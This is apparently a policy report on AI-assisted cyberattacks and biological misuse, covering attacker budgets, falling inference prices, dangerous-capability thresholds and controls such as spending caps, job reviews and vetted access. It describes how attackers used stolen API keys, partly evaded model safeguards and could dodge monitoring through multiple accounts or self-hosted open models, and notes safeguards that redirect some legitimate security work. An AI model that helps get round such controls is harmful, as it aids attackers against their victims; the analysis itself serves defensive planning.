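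Attackers may also avoid new flaws because they don't need them. Somebody who can enter hundreds of networks through weak passwords has little reason to spend $20,000 searching an operating system for a new one. Models often use simple methods too. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes that when models from four developers reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means. If defenders fixed the easy weaknesses, attackers would have more reason to pay for new ones, and only then would we be able to tell from the record how many attackers could find them.

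Anthropic argues that criminals and state-backed groups now differ more in intent than in sophistication. But one of its own cases suggests that expertise still matters in deciding what to steal. A Russian espionage group targeted specific Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, then spent several days working out the design of a stolen drone vision system. AI agents did much of the technical work, but an ordinary criminal would probably not have known which system was worth the effort.

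### Stealing a token budget

An attacker's wealth is a poor guide to how many tokens they can use, because attackers skilled at theft can use other people's accounts. Software usually connects to a model through an API key, a kind of password, and the provider bills the key's owner for the use. The hacktivist ran the whole campaign for a month on stolen keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

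A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model. The attacker had already stolen keys to existing models, but every attempt to access the unreleased one failed.

### The rise since September 2026

ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* quotes a forecast by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that, up to 2027, AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods. The NCSC also expected AI tools to enable more groups to break into networks.

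As late as 3 November 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two periods overlap, so officials may have needed weeks to recognise the change.

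*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks, which attackers combine with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. These frameworks are scaffolds that security professionals built to test their own defences. Organisations in several sectors have reported attacks that used them. The NCSC found that attackers had become faster and more persistent but had not exploited any new weaknesses. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attacker a foothold for later work.

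The use of cheap models suggests that many of the attackers in the NCSC's account have small budgets, but a wealthy group might also choose an open model to avoid a company's monitoring.

### Biology cases involve working scientists

There is much less public evidence of biological misuse, and it involves a different kind of user. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of research on dangerous viruses or toxins. All the people involved were working scientists, and several had state support. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Their work could have led to treatments or to weapons, and the report describes no attack or victim in any of the five cases.

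The help they received varied. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but safeguards on the stronger models limited the researcher to weaker ones. Anthropic judged that Claude had mainly given clerical help with planning and data analysis. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The proposed work still required a specialised laboratory and people able to use it.

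These cases include no novices, but that is only weak evidence that novices are not trying. Anthropic designed its biological safeguards mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, so a novice's attempt may end in a refusal and never become a case study. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions. The search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but it would not have found an amateur working alone.

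Outsiders cannot easily check these accounts. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that journalists repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without question. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. Computer attacks are easier to corroborate, since victims and other companies have their own evidence. Microsoft, for example, had already published a report on one of the Russian espionage group's methods.

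A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while developing guided rockets. Safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. A test firing apparently failed, and the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The group already had the hardware and some expertise, and used Claude for software work its existing programme lacked the skills to do.

### How representative are the recorded cases?

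*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers the largest public sample, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

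Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. This doesn't show that skill hardly matters, because the score measures how concerning an account's activity is, not whether an attack succeeded. A skilled attacker could succeed far more often than an unskilled one with the same score.

The way accounts were selected could also make the correlation between skill and risk look weaker than it is. Unskilled users may be noticed only when they do something alarming, and careful experts may not be noticed at all. The sample would then lack harmless novices and some of the most dangerous experts, the two groups that would strengthen the correlation most. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which may have excluded people who tried something briefly and gave up.

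Investigators have to infer an attacker's skill from what they can see. One Russian-speaking developer in the 2025 report understood the inner workings of Windows but still relied heavily on Claude to write malware. This person might have looked like a novice to someone who saw only the requests for code. An unskilled person can also look like an expert, because their AI agent can produce professional work. Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation.

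Anthropic sees only the use of Claude, so its record may end partway through an operation if the attacker switches to another company's model. An attacker using an open-weight model has no company account to ban, and Lawfare describes these models as already extremely useful for coordinating attacks. The NCSC's evidence helps fill this gap because it includes reports from the organisations under attack.

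Case studies overrepresent unusual attackers. Anthropic says that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The company also has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it can catch people who misuse them, and this could affect which cases it publishes.

Some attacks also appear in more than one public record. The 2025 espionage campaign is in Anthropic's original report, the analysis by Guru and colleagues, and MITRE's catalogue. OECD's *AI-Augmented Cyberattack Compromises 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Globally* (2026) is an entry in an incident database that draws on news articles, so the database may omit attacks that no journalist covers.

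The most serious gap in the evidence is the lack of data on failed attempts. Amazon's investigation found more than 600 compromised firewalls, but nobody knows how many other people tried something similar and gave up. Without data on their attempts and spending, researchers cannot calculate the cost per successful attack or how much skill improves the odds. AI companies could provide some of this data by publishing the token use of banned accounts, including those whose users achieved nothing. The companies already measure token use for billing, and the totals would not reveal how to carry out an attack.

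## Which attackers should be planned for, and how do falling prices change the list?

The public record leaves out most failed attempts, so it can't show how likely each kind of attacker is to succeed. A company or government deciding what to guard against therefore needs a threat model, a description of who might cause a harm, what resources they have and how they would go about it. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI builds one for each dangerous capability it tracks. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

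### Five classes of attacker

The table sorts attackers by budget and skill. The budgets are invented and show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Attacker | Budget for model use (invented) | Specialist skill | Can pay for a $100,000 run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | $1,000 | None | No |
| Skilled individual | $5,000 | In one field | No |
| Criminal group | $200,000 | In fraud or ordinary hacking, rarely in research | Yes |
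| Funded organisation | $5 million | Only if it can recruit | Yes |
| State | $10 million or more | In most fields | Yes |

Real attackers do not always fit these categories. The hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys had a larger token budget than they could have bought with their own money.

Suppose a harmful project costs $100,000 in model use, as the attack on HAWK did. If money is the only limit, criminal groups and funded organisations gain most, because they could already pay but lacked the specialists. A state can pay too, but it probably already employs people who could do the work, so the model mainly lets it do more. Neither of the individuals can afford the project.

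If expertise is the limit and model use is cheap, the skilled individual gains most, because someone who could perhaps have carried out one attack slowly can now do the work of a team. Extra spending does little for the novice. If the project needs both a specialist and $100,000, only states and funded organisations with the right recruits can attempt it. Aum Shinrikyo had wealth and trained scientists but still failed with biological weapons, so even a funded organisation that employs scientists may not have the right recruits.

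The effect of a fall in price depends on whether a project needs money, expertise or both. If the same run cost $1,000, both individuals would join the list where money alone is enough, but only the skilled individual would join where the project also needs expertise. Where expertise is the only limit, the lower price would add nobody.

### Many unlikely attackers or a few capable ones

If *N* people or groups are willing to attempt an attack, and each has a probability *P* of succeeding, the expected number of successes is *N* × *P*. Suppose ten capable groups each have a 0.3 chance of success, and ten thousand individuals each have a 0.0001 chance. On average, the groups would produce three successes and the individuals one, so the groups would be the larger threat.

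Now suppose a better model raises each individual's chance of success to 0.001. The individuals would then produce ten successes on average, and the groups could match that only if every group succeeded.

A trial could miss a change of this kind, because 999 in 1,000 individuals would still fail. The Active Site laboratory trial had 153 participants. If each person in a trial of that size had a 0.001 chance of completing a task, there would be an 86% chance that nobody did. The result would then look the same as if the model had made no difference.

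The formula also leaves out how much damage each success does. If a group's success is a hundred times as harmful as an individual's, the three expected successes by groups would do 30 times as much harm as the ten by individuals. *N* can also grow, because people who would never have tried may do so once they see others succeed. And one skilled person can raise all the individuals' chances at once by releasing a finished tool. The hacking frameworks that the NCSC blames for cheaper attacks spread in this way.

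### Should studies start with experts or with novices?

Similar arithmetic underlies a dispute about whom uplift studies should recruit. If one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if able to, a country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, but a group of 200,000 biologists with doctorates would contain only 0.2 on average. For the biologists to produce as many expected successes, each would need 1,500 times a novice's chance of success. This is possible if a novice's chance is 0.0001, which would put the biologist's at 0.15, but not if it is 0.001, because the biologist's would have to be 1.5.

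In reply, people who want to study experts first argue that timing matters more than numbers. Specialists know what to ask and can discard bad answers, so they are likely to benefit from a new model before novices do. If researchers test only novices, they may detect a danger long after specialists could have exploited it. The historical cases also involve trained people, such as the Aum Shinrikyo members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and the army biodefence scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters.

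Many people fall between the two groups. The US had 131,500 graduates in biology and related subjects in 2022. Ten years at that rate would produce about 1.3 million graduates, including roughly one willing attacker if the share is one in a million. This person might already have the basic laboratory skills and need help with only a few steps, which a model could provide more easily than complete training.

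Experts are harder to study than novices. People with no laboratory experience are fairly similar, so random assignment will usually produce two comparable groups of 75. But a virologist with three years of experience differs greatly from one with twenty, and in a trial with six people per group, most of the best virologists could end up in one group by chance.

One solution is to recruit many more experts. Another is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with a model and a similar task without it, so researchers can compare each expert's results with and without the model. Half the experts use the model first, in case practice on the first task helps with the second. Basque and colleagues similarly gave each reverse engineer AI help on one of two programs. The main difficulty is finding two tasks that are equally hard.

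The case for starting with experts is stronger in biology than in hacking. Trained biologists have so far produced more feasible plans than less specialised people using the same model, so a danger would probably appear among the biologists first. In hacking, agents running in ordinary software have already solved all the challenges from RAND's trial with novices, for less than $20, so studies of experts can no longer give early warning of attacks of that difficulty.

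### Company thresholds name a skill level

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and both refer to the user's skill. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected equipment to complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

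A "novice" in this framework is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject, which is a higher bar than the word suggests. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had backgrounds in film or English and would probably not meet it. OpenAI measures a model's help against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before chatbots, so a model cannot pass merely because it is no more helpful than the last one.

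Neither threshold covers a model that would help trained scientists make a known weapon but be of little use to novices. This gap matters to the dispute about experts because such a model would increase the danger from the people most likely to succeed.

Anthropic draws a similar distinction. Its biological safeguards are mainly meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and it separately assesses whether a model could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new one.

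OpenAI's thresholds for hacking describe how much a model can do without a person. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention. It also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. A user of such a model would need almost no skill.

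OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced in September that Astra was the first model to reach this level. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. Astra also used far fewer tokens than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of these thresholds includes a budget. A model that cost $1 million per exploit would mainly help states, while one that cost $100 would help almost anyone, yet both could meet the Critical definition. Cost does appear in the framework's criteria for deciding which capabilities to track. One criterion is that existing tools could not already cause the same harm at that scale, by that actor or "for that cost", so a large enough fall in price could count as a new danger.

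OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. The changes it outlined concern monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment, and do not include an assumed budget for attackers.

### How much should a safety test spend?

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that tests of dangerous capabilities are misleading unless they account for how much an attacker could spend. In slides for a Stanford (2026) course on reinforcement learning, Brown puts the typical budget for such tests at under $100 and notes that a dedicated state could easily spend $10 million on inference. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown proposes plotting performance against computing power and updating companies' preparedness frameworks to reflect realistic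 heavy use.

$10 million is 100,000 times $100, or about 17 doublings. In AISI's hacking exercises, each doubling of the budget added around five percentage points, but AISI measured this over fewer than five doublings, which is too few to safely extend the trend across another 12. We can therefore infer very little from the score on a $100 test about what a state could achieve.

States can also spend their money on people. At *TasteVal*'s rate of $119 an hour, $10 million would pay a researcher for about 84,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work. To judge how much a model adds to a state's abilities, a tester would have to compare what $10 million of inference achieves with what researchers hired for the same sum could do without the model. A much cheaper test may be enough for a novice, who can't hire researchers instead.

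The practical objection is that testers can rarely afford expensive tests. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten runs cost about $850. At $10 million per run, ten runs of one model on one exercise would cost $100 million.

Even ordinary testing can be expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) report in *The Price of Progress* that some models now cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and warn that such costs can exclude small academic groups. In biology, a larger token budget would also give a small number of experts more plans to mark.

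Testers could instead use cheaper runs to estimate how a model would perform with a larger budget. AISI is developing ways to do this. It is also trying to define the smallest budget that makes a test informative, by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model reach harder tasks. AISI's free tool optstop saves money by ending tests once their results are precise enough.

Forecasts based on runs with small token budgets can fail when success requires a long series of steps. No model that AISI tested completed the simulated attack "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test limited to 10 million would have recorded no completions, leaving no trend in completions to extend. Counting the steps each model finished gives an earlier sign of progress.

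A cheap test can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. If a model stays below a danger threshold when testers spend $100, the company still needs to know whether it would cross that threshold with $1,000, which a novice might spend, or with $200,000, which a criminal group might spend.

### How fast does the price fall?

Any budget in a threat model soon goes out of date, because the price of a given result falls each year. Gundlach and colleagues measured the decline from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token available at the time, then compared models with similar scores. This method accounts for newer models often writing much more before answering.

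The table gives their estimates for the best-value models, excluding any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score. A factor of 5 means the price falls to a fifth each year.

| Benchmark | Annual fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

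The software estimate is the closest of the three to hacking, but it comes from only 13 data points. Its interval extends below 1, so the data are compatible with a rising price.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also puts the fall in cost at "very roughly" five to ten times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, and by December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or roughly fivefold in a year.

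Some other estimates are much higher. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found price falls of 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the task, but it used the price per token and did not account for models' long chains of reasoning. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* implies a 64-fold fall each year, but it also describes typical falls of more than 100 times over two years, which could be as little as tenfold a year.

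The next table applies four rates to a run that costs $100,000 today. The lowest and highest are the rates that Gundlach and colleagues found for the weakest and strongest groups of models on GPQA-Diamond.

| Annual fall in price | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | $58,800 | $34,600 | $20,400 |
| 5 times | $20,000 | $4,000 | $800 |
| 10 times | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
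| 31 times | $3,200 | $104 | $3 |

If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, the skilled individual with $5,000 could afford a run like the one that broke HAWK in July 2026 after 16 to 22 months, and the novice with $1,000 could afford it after two to three years. The same run would cost $500 sometime between late 2028 and late 2029.

In the formula for expected successes, a lower price increases the number of people able to try. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people are willing to try, of whom 1% could raise $100,000 and half could raise $1,000. If the price fell from $100,000 to $1,000, the number able to try would rise from 100 to 5,000. If each had a 0.001 chance of success, expected successes would rise from 0.1 to 5. But if success requires a specialist and none of them has one, expected successes stay at zero whatever the price.

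### Why the fall may not continue

No one has measured how fast the price of original research falls. The estimates of falling prices come from benchmarks, on which small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well. Epoch AI notes that such models seem more likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, and that models below a certain size may not work well as general agents. A cheap model could therefore match Mythos on benchmarks and still be unable to repeat the 60 hours of work behind the HAWK attack.

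Part of the past fall in prices also came from competition between sellers, who can cut their profit margins only so far. To separate this from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can host and which therefore sell for close to what they cost to run. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed a threefold annual fall in price to better algorithms. If only the fall from better algorithms continued, the $100,000 run would still cost about $11,000 after two years, more than either individual could pay.

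Human work does not get cheaper as fast as model use. The AES attack cost about $100,000 in model use, and 300 hours of checking would add $35,700 at *TasteVal*'s hourly rate. If model use became ten times cheaper and the price of checking stayed the same, the total would fall about threefold, from $135,700 to $45,700.

Meanwhile, the best available results are becoming more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of getting the top score on their three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This can happen even as prices fall, because each improvement can take far more computing power than the last. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score needs a hundred times as much of it, the top score costs ten times more. Wealthy attackers therefore keep an advantage in the newest capabilities, which poorer attackers get later.

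By then the abilities may be less useful. HAWK's designers have already withdrawn it, so someone who could repeat the attack for $500 in 2029 would probably have nothing to use it on. Software flaws also become less useful to attackers if defenders find and repair them first, but many people are slow to install updates, and a novice can still attack them.

### Four to seven months behind

A delay before attackers can freely use a capability gives defenders time to act on it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this delay for hacking by comparing open-weight models with the closed models that performed about as well. AISI used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest require a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest usually require someone with more than ten years of experience. Each model had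 five attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older. Both gaps were shorter than the gaps of six to ten months in 2025. AISI found the same matches when it raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks, so the shorter gaps do not depend on a low token limit.

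The open models did less well in long attacks. In "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even at release. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so they may be less far behind than these results suggest.

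The open models were much cheaper as well, at their developers' advertised prices.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, per task | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, per task | $12.50 | $0.28 |
| Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and GLM-5.2, per 100 million tokens | $85 | $46 |
| Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, per 100 million tokens | $85 | $1.19 |

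DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much per task as a model five months older. At Gundlach and colleagues' rates, a fall that large would take 1.5 to 2.5 years. But this comparison covers only tasks that both models solved every time, which are likely to be the easier ones. For $85, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times on a simulated network, but this would achieve little if every run stopped at the same obstacle.

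Open models may take longer than usual to match the newest closed ones. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were among the largest advances in hacking ability it had ever recorded. If the usual delay applied, open models would catch up with them between August and November. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, shortly before its developer was due to publish the weights. It performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

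That was only three months after Mythos Preview, so the result does not show that the delay has grown. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 was still better than GLM-5.2, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits.

Planners should expect a hacking capability to reach attackers with small budgets within a year or two of first appearing in an expensive closed model, though for short tasks it may take only a few months. They should plan for novices wherever the model can do the whole job and check its own work. They should plan for skilled individuals sooner, because people who can direct a cheaper model and notice its mistakes can use it before it is able to work alone.

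Cheaper tokens would change the list much less in biology, where AISI's figures do not apply. Even for the heaviest user in the Active Site trial, free tokens would have cut the cost per participant by less than 0.5%, and that user would still have had to learn the laboratory work.

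## Can limits on computing or vetted access prevent misuse?

A control prevents misuse only if it withholds something the attacker cannot easily get elsewhere. A limit on computing power could stop a novice who needs a large token budget, but it would hardly affect a specialist who needs only a few dollars of model use. The table lists the main controls, what each restricts and its status in December 2026.

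| Control | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training-compute thresholds | Building powerful models without oversight | Law in the EU and California |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Rented computing power | Proposal |
| Spending limits and reviews of large jobs | Tokens | Company policy |
| Vetted access | The strongest or least restricted models | Company policy |
| Screening of DNA orders | Biological materials | US framework for federally funded buyers; EU proposal |

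### Thresholds on training

A training-compute threshold is the number of training calculations above which a model's developer has extra duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model and reduce serious risks, among other duties. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 calculations, together with a company's revenue, to decide which developers must meet its transparency rules. A 2023 US executive order also used 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of possible controls on inference, describes comparable UK rules as still emerging and without statutory force.

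Ord (2025) explains the reasoning behind these rules in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. For years, models trained with more computing power became more capable in a fairly predictable way, so regulators could use computing power to pick out the few models most likely to be dangerous and leave the rest of the industry alone. Developers also know roughly how much computing power a training run will take before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

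Using more computing power for inference weakens the link between the amount used in training and a model's capability. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the EU threshold. With 10,000 times as much inference, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27 calculations, 100 times the threshold.

A MIRI fellow's analysis of inference scaling, which is not the institute's official position, compared how many tokens models trained with different amounts of computing needed to answer a set of advanced science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 calculations needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The analysis's summary gives a 25-fold difference, which is higher than these token counts imply.

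Ord's example requires three such tenfold steps. At 14 times the tokens per step, they would take about 3,000 times as much inference, and at 25 times, about 16,000. Ord's figure of 10,000 lies between these, so the two analyses roughly agree on how much inference can replace a given amount of training. They differ on how far this substitution can go. In MIRI's analysis, performance levelled off at some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at every token limit. Ord accepts that such plateaus exist, but notes that companies keep finding ways to use more inference before reaching them. OpenAI's o3, for example, could use 10,000 times as much as the smaller o1-mini.

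Using more tokens to make up for a smaller model also seems to work worst on the hardest tasks. MIRI's analysis compared two open-weight models from OpenAI, one trained with nine times as much computing as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On an easier test, the smaller model gained more. If a dangerous project resembles the harder test, a small model with a large token budget may be a poor substitute for a frontier model.

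MIRI's analysis did not cover repeated sampling, which is one of the best ways to spend a large budget on hacking. It used mostly science and mathematics benchmarks, and it relied on estimates of how much training most closed models had received. The ratio of 14 is therefore a rough guide even for exam questions, and it may not hold when models search software for flaws.

The protection a 14-fold difference gives depends on what the user wants. A company with millions of customers could hardly afford to multiply its running costs by 14. Someone who wants a single result would pay $140 for a run that would otherwise cost $10. Ord makes a similar point about stolen models. A thief who wants to run a business on one still has to pay for inference, but a thief who needs help with a few tasks can concentrate the spending on those.

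Ord does not conclude that governments should drop thresholds, since the most capable models are still likely to be those with the most training. Governments could set a lower threshold, such as 10^24, for models trained to use a lot of inference, although this would complicate the rules. They could also regulate models by how they perform in tests that allow a lot of inference. The EU AI Act already allows officials to designate a model as risky because of its capabilities, while California's law does not. The EU Act's code of practice also includes inference among the factors developers should consider when they assess risk, although the Act's threshold counts only training.

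MIRI has proposed a much stricter international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval for those above 10^22. This could prevent stronger models from appearing, but people could still run open-weight models they had already downloaded.

A law could instead set a threshold for inference, but officials would have trouble deciding what to count. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that several organisations may operate the same agent, possibly without knowing about one another. An agent may also retrieve information that took a lot of computing to produce. For example, someone who downloads a finished hacking tool benefits from all the inference used to make it, but their own use would look small.

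### Checking customers and capping their spending

Thresholds apply to companies that build models, but most people who misuse a model only run it. Inference-side controls apply when a model is run. One proposal, which Ansari traces to Egan and Heim, would require companies that rent out computing power to verify their customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind for foreign customers in January 2024. Cloud providers could also keep records and cut off customers who break the rules.

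These ideas were designed for training. A company training a frontier model is a large customer that rents thousands of processors for months, so checking its identity is simple. Inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many from other software. The same cloud companies handle both, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how to run the checks for inference.

The size of a bill reveals little about how a model is being used. Suppose a software company has 200 programmers who each use $500 of model time a month. The company spends $100,000 a month, as much as the entire attack on HAWK. That attack took about 60 hours, so the model cost roughly $1,700 an hour. The company spends $625 an hour if its programmers work 160 hours a month. The attack's hourly rate is less than three times the company's, and a larger company would easily exceed it.

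Unusually large jobs can be lawful too. Carlini's compiler cost $20,000, and the output tokens for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have cost $240,000 at list prices. By contrast, agents solved every challenge from RAND's hacking trial for less than $20 in total, about the price of a month's chatbot subscription. A limit low enough to stop such hacking would affect nearly every paying customer.

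A limit between these extremes would at least slow the expensive projects. Developers already limit how much some new customers can spend each month, mainly for commercial reasons. Suppose they set a cap of $1,000 a month for everyone whose identity they had not verified. The table applies this cap to four examples of model use.

| Model use | Cost | Time needed under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| One average attempt at an AISI hacking exercise | $10 | None (100 attempts fit in a month) |
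| Rough estimate for the 2025 espionage campaign | $3,600 | 4 months |
| Search of the operating system OpenBSD | $20,000 | 20 months |
| Attack on HAWK | $100,000 | Over 8 years |

The cap would seriously hinder anyone who has $100,000 but cannot pass an identity check, which could include some criminal groups. It would barely hinder a skilled individual with a $5,000 budget who already knows where to look. Someone would also have to keep lowering the cap as prices fall. If they fall five- to tenfold a year, $1,000 will buy in two years what costs $25,000 to $100,000 today.

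A cap could also limit the damage from stolen API keys, like those the hacktivist used for a month. A sudden rise in spending might have alerted the owners, and a cap would have reduced their losses. But a person can get around a cap on each account by using several accounts, unless the provider can tell that the same person controls them, so spending limits depend on identity checks.

### Reviewing large jobs

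A provider could have someone review a large job instead of blocking it. At *TasteVal*'s rate of $119 an hour, a one-hour review would add about 0.1% to the cost of a $100,000 project, but it would cost about 12 times as much as a $10 run.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50,000 customers a year run projects costing over $100,000, and that ten of them intend harm. An automatic filter flags nine of the ten, along with 1% of the others. Reviewers would examine about 509 projects, for around $61,000. Only one flagged project in 57 would be harmful, but reviewing them all would be manageable. If the same filter flagged 1% of 100 million runs costing $10 each, the reviews would cost $119 million.

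The reviewers would still need a way to recognise a harmful project. A criminal searching an operating system for flaws and a company testing the same system may send nearly identical requests. They differ in who they are, whether they have permission and what they will do with the results. A reviewer who sees only the token count and the requests may not be able to tell them apart.

Delays would probably hurt defenders most. Defenders have more reason to run very large searches because they have to find as many flaws as possible, while an attacker needs only one usable flaw. Ansari also warns that inspecting individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does, and that the law on such monitoring is underdeveloped.

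### Models that no company is watching

None of these controls applies to somebody who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. No provider is involved, so nobody can check the user's identity, limit the number of tokens or notice an unusual job. This matters more as open models catch up with closed ones.

Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 of them rely on technology that large commercial providers already use. But Ansari judged these ready on the assumption that the company running the model cooperates and the user has at most moderate ability. None of the 20 was adequate against a capable state running a model itself. People who retrain an open model can remove its built-in protections, although controls on the platform where it runs may survive. Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms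 and agreed on five.

Customer checks could still apply when somebody rents hardware to run an open model, but the order might be too small to notice. At *TasteVal*'s price of $2.50 an hour for a high-end processor, $100,000 would rent eight of them for 5,000 hours, or about seven months. A rule meant to identify frontier training runs would not cover a customer that small. Ord adds that training works best in one large data centre, while inference can easily be spread across many locations. This would make monitoring large data centres and controlling chip exports less effective.

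Expensive inference makes an open model somewhat less dangerous, because a person who downloads it for free must still pay to run it. The protection is weakest for projects that need only a few cheap runs.

### How vetted access works

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can decide who may use the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations, and in June it added about 150 more across 15 countries. CyberScoop reported that the model had by then found over 10,000 serious vulnerabilities.

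After the free credits ran out, the model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so $100,000 would buy 800 million output tokens. A criminal group could afford this, so the obstacle was getting permission to use the model.

Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with extra safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that these safeguards blocked some high-risk requests about hacking and biology and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the safeguards were deliberately cautious and would also redirect some legitimate security work. The weaker model had its own safeguards but was capable enough to break most of the cryptographic schemes with known practical attacks.

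OpenAI initially offered its security models more widely than Anthropic did. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's small group of organisations with OpenAI's tiers, in which users who pass stricter checks can use more permissive models. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), verified users met fewer refusals when they analysed malware or tested fixes, but safeguards still blocked requests such as stealing passwords or attacking somebody else's systems.

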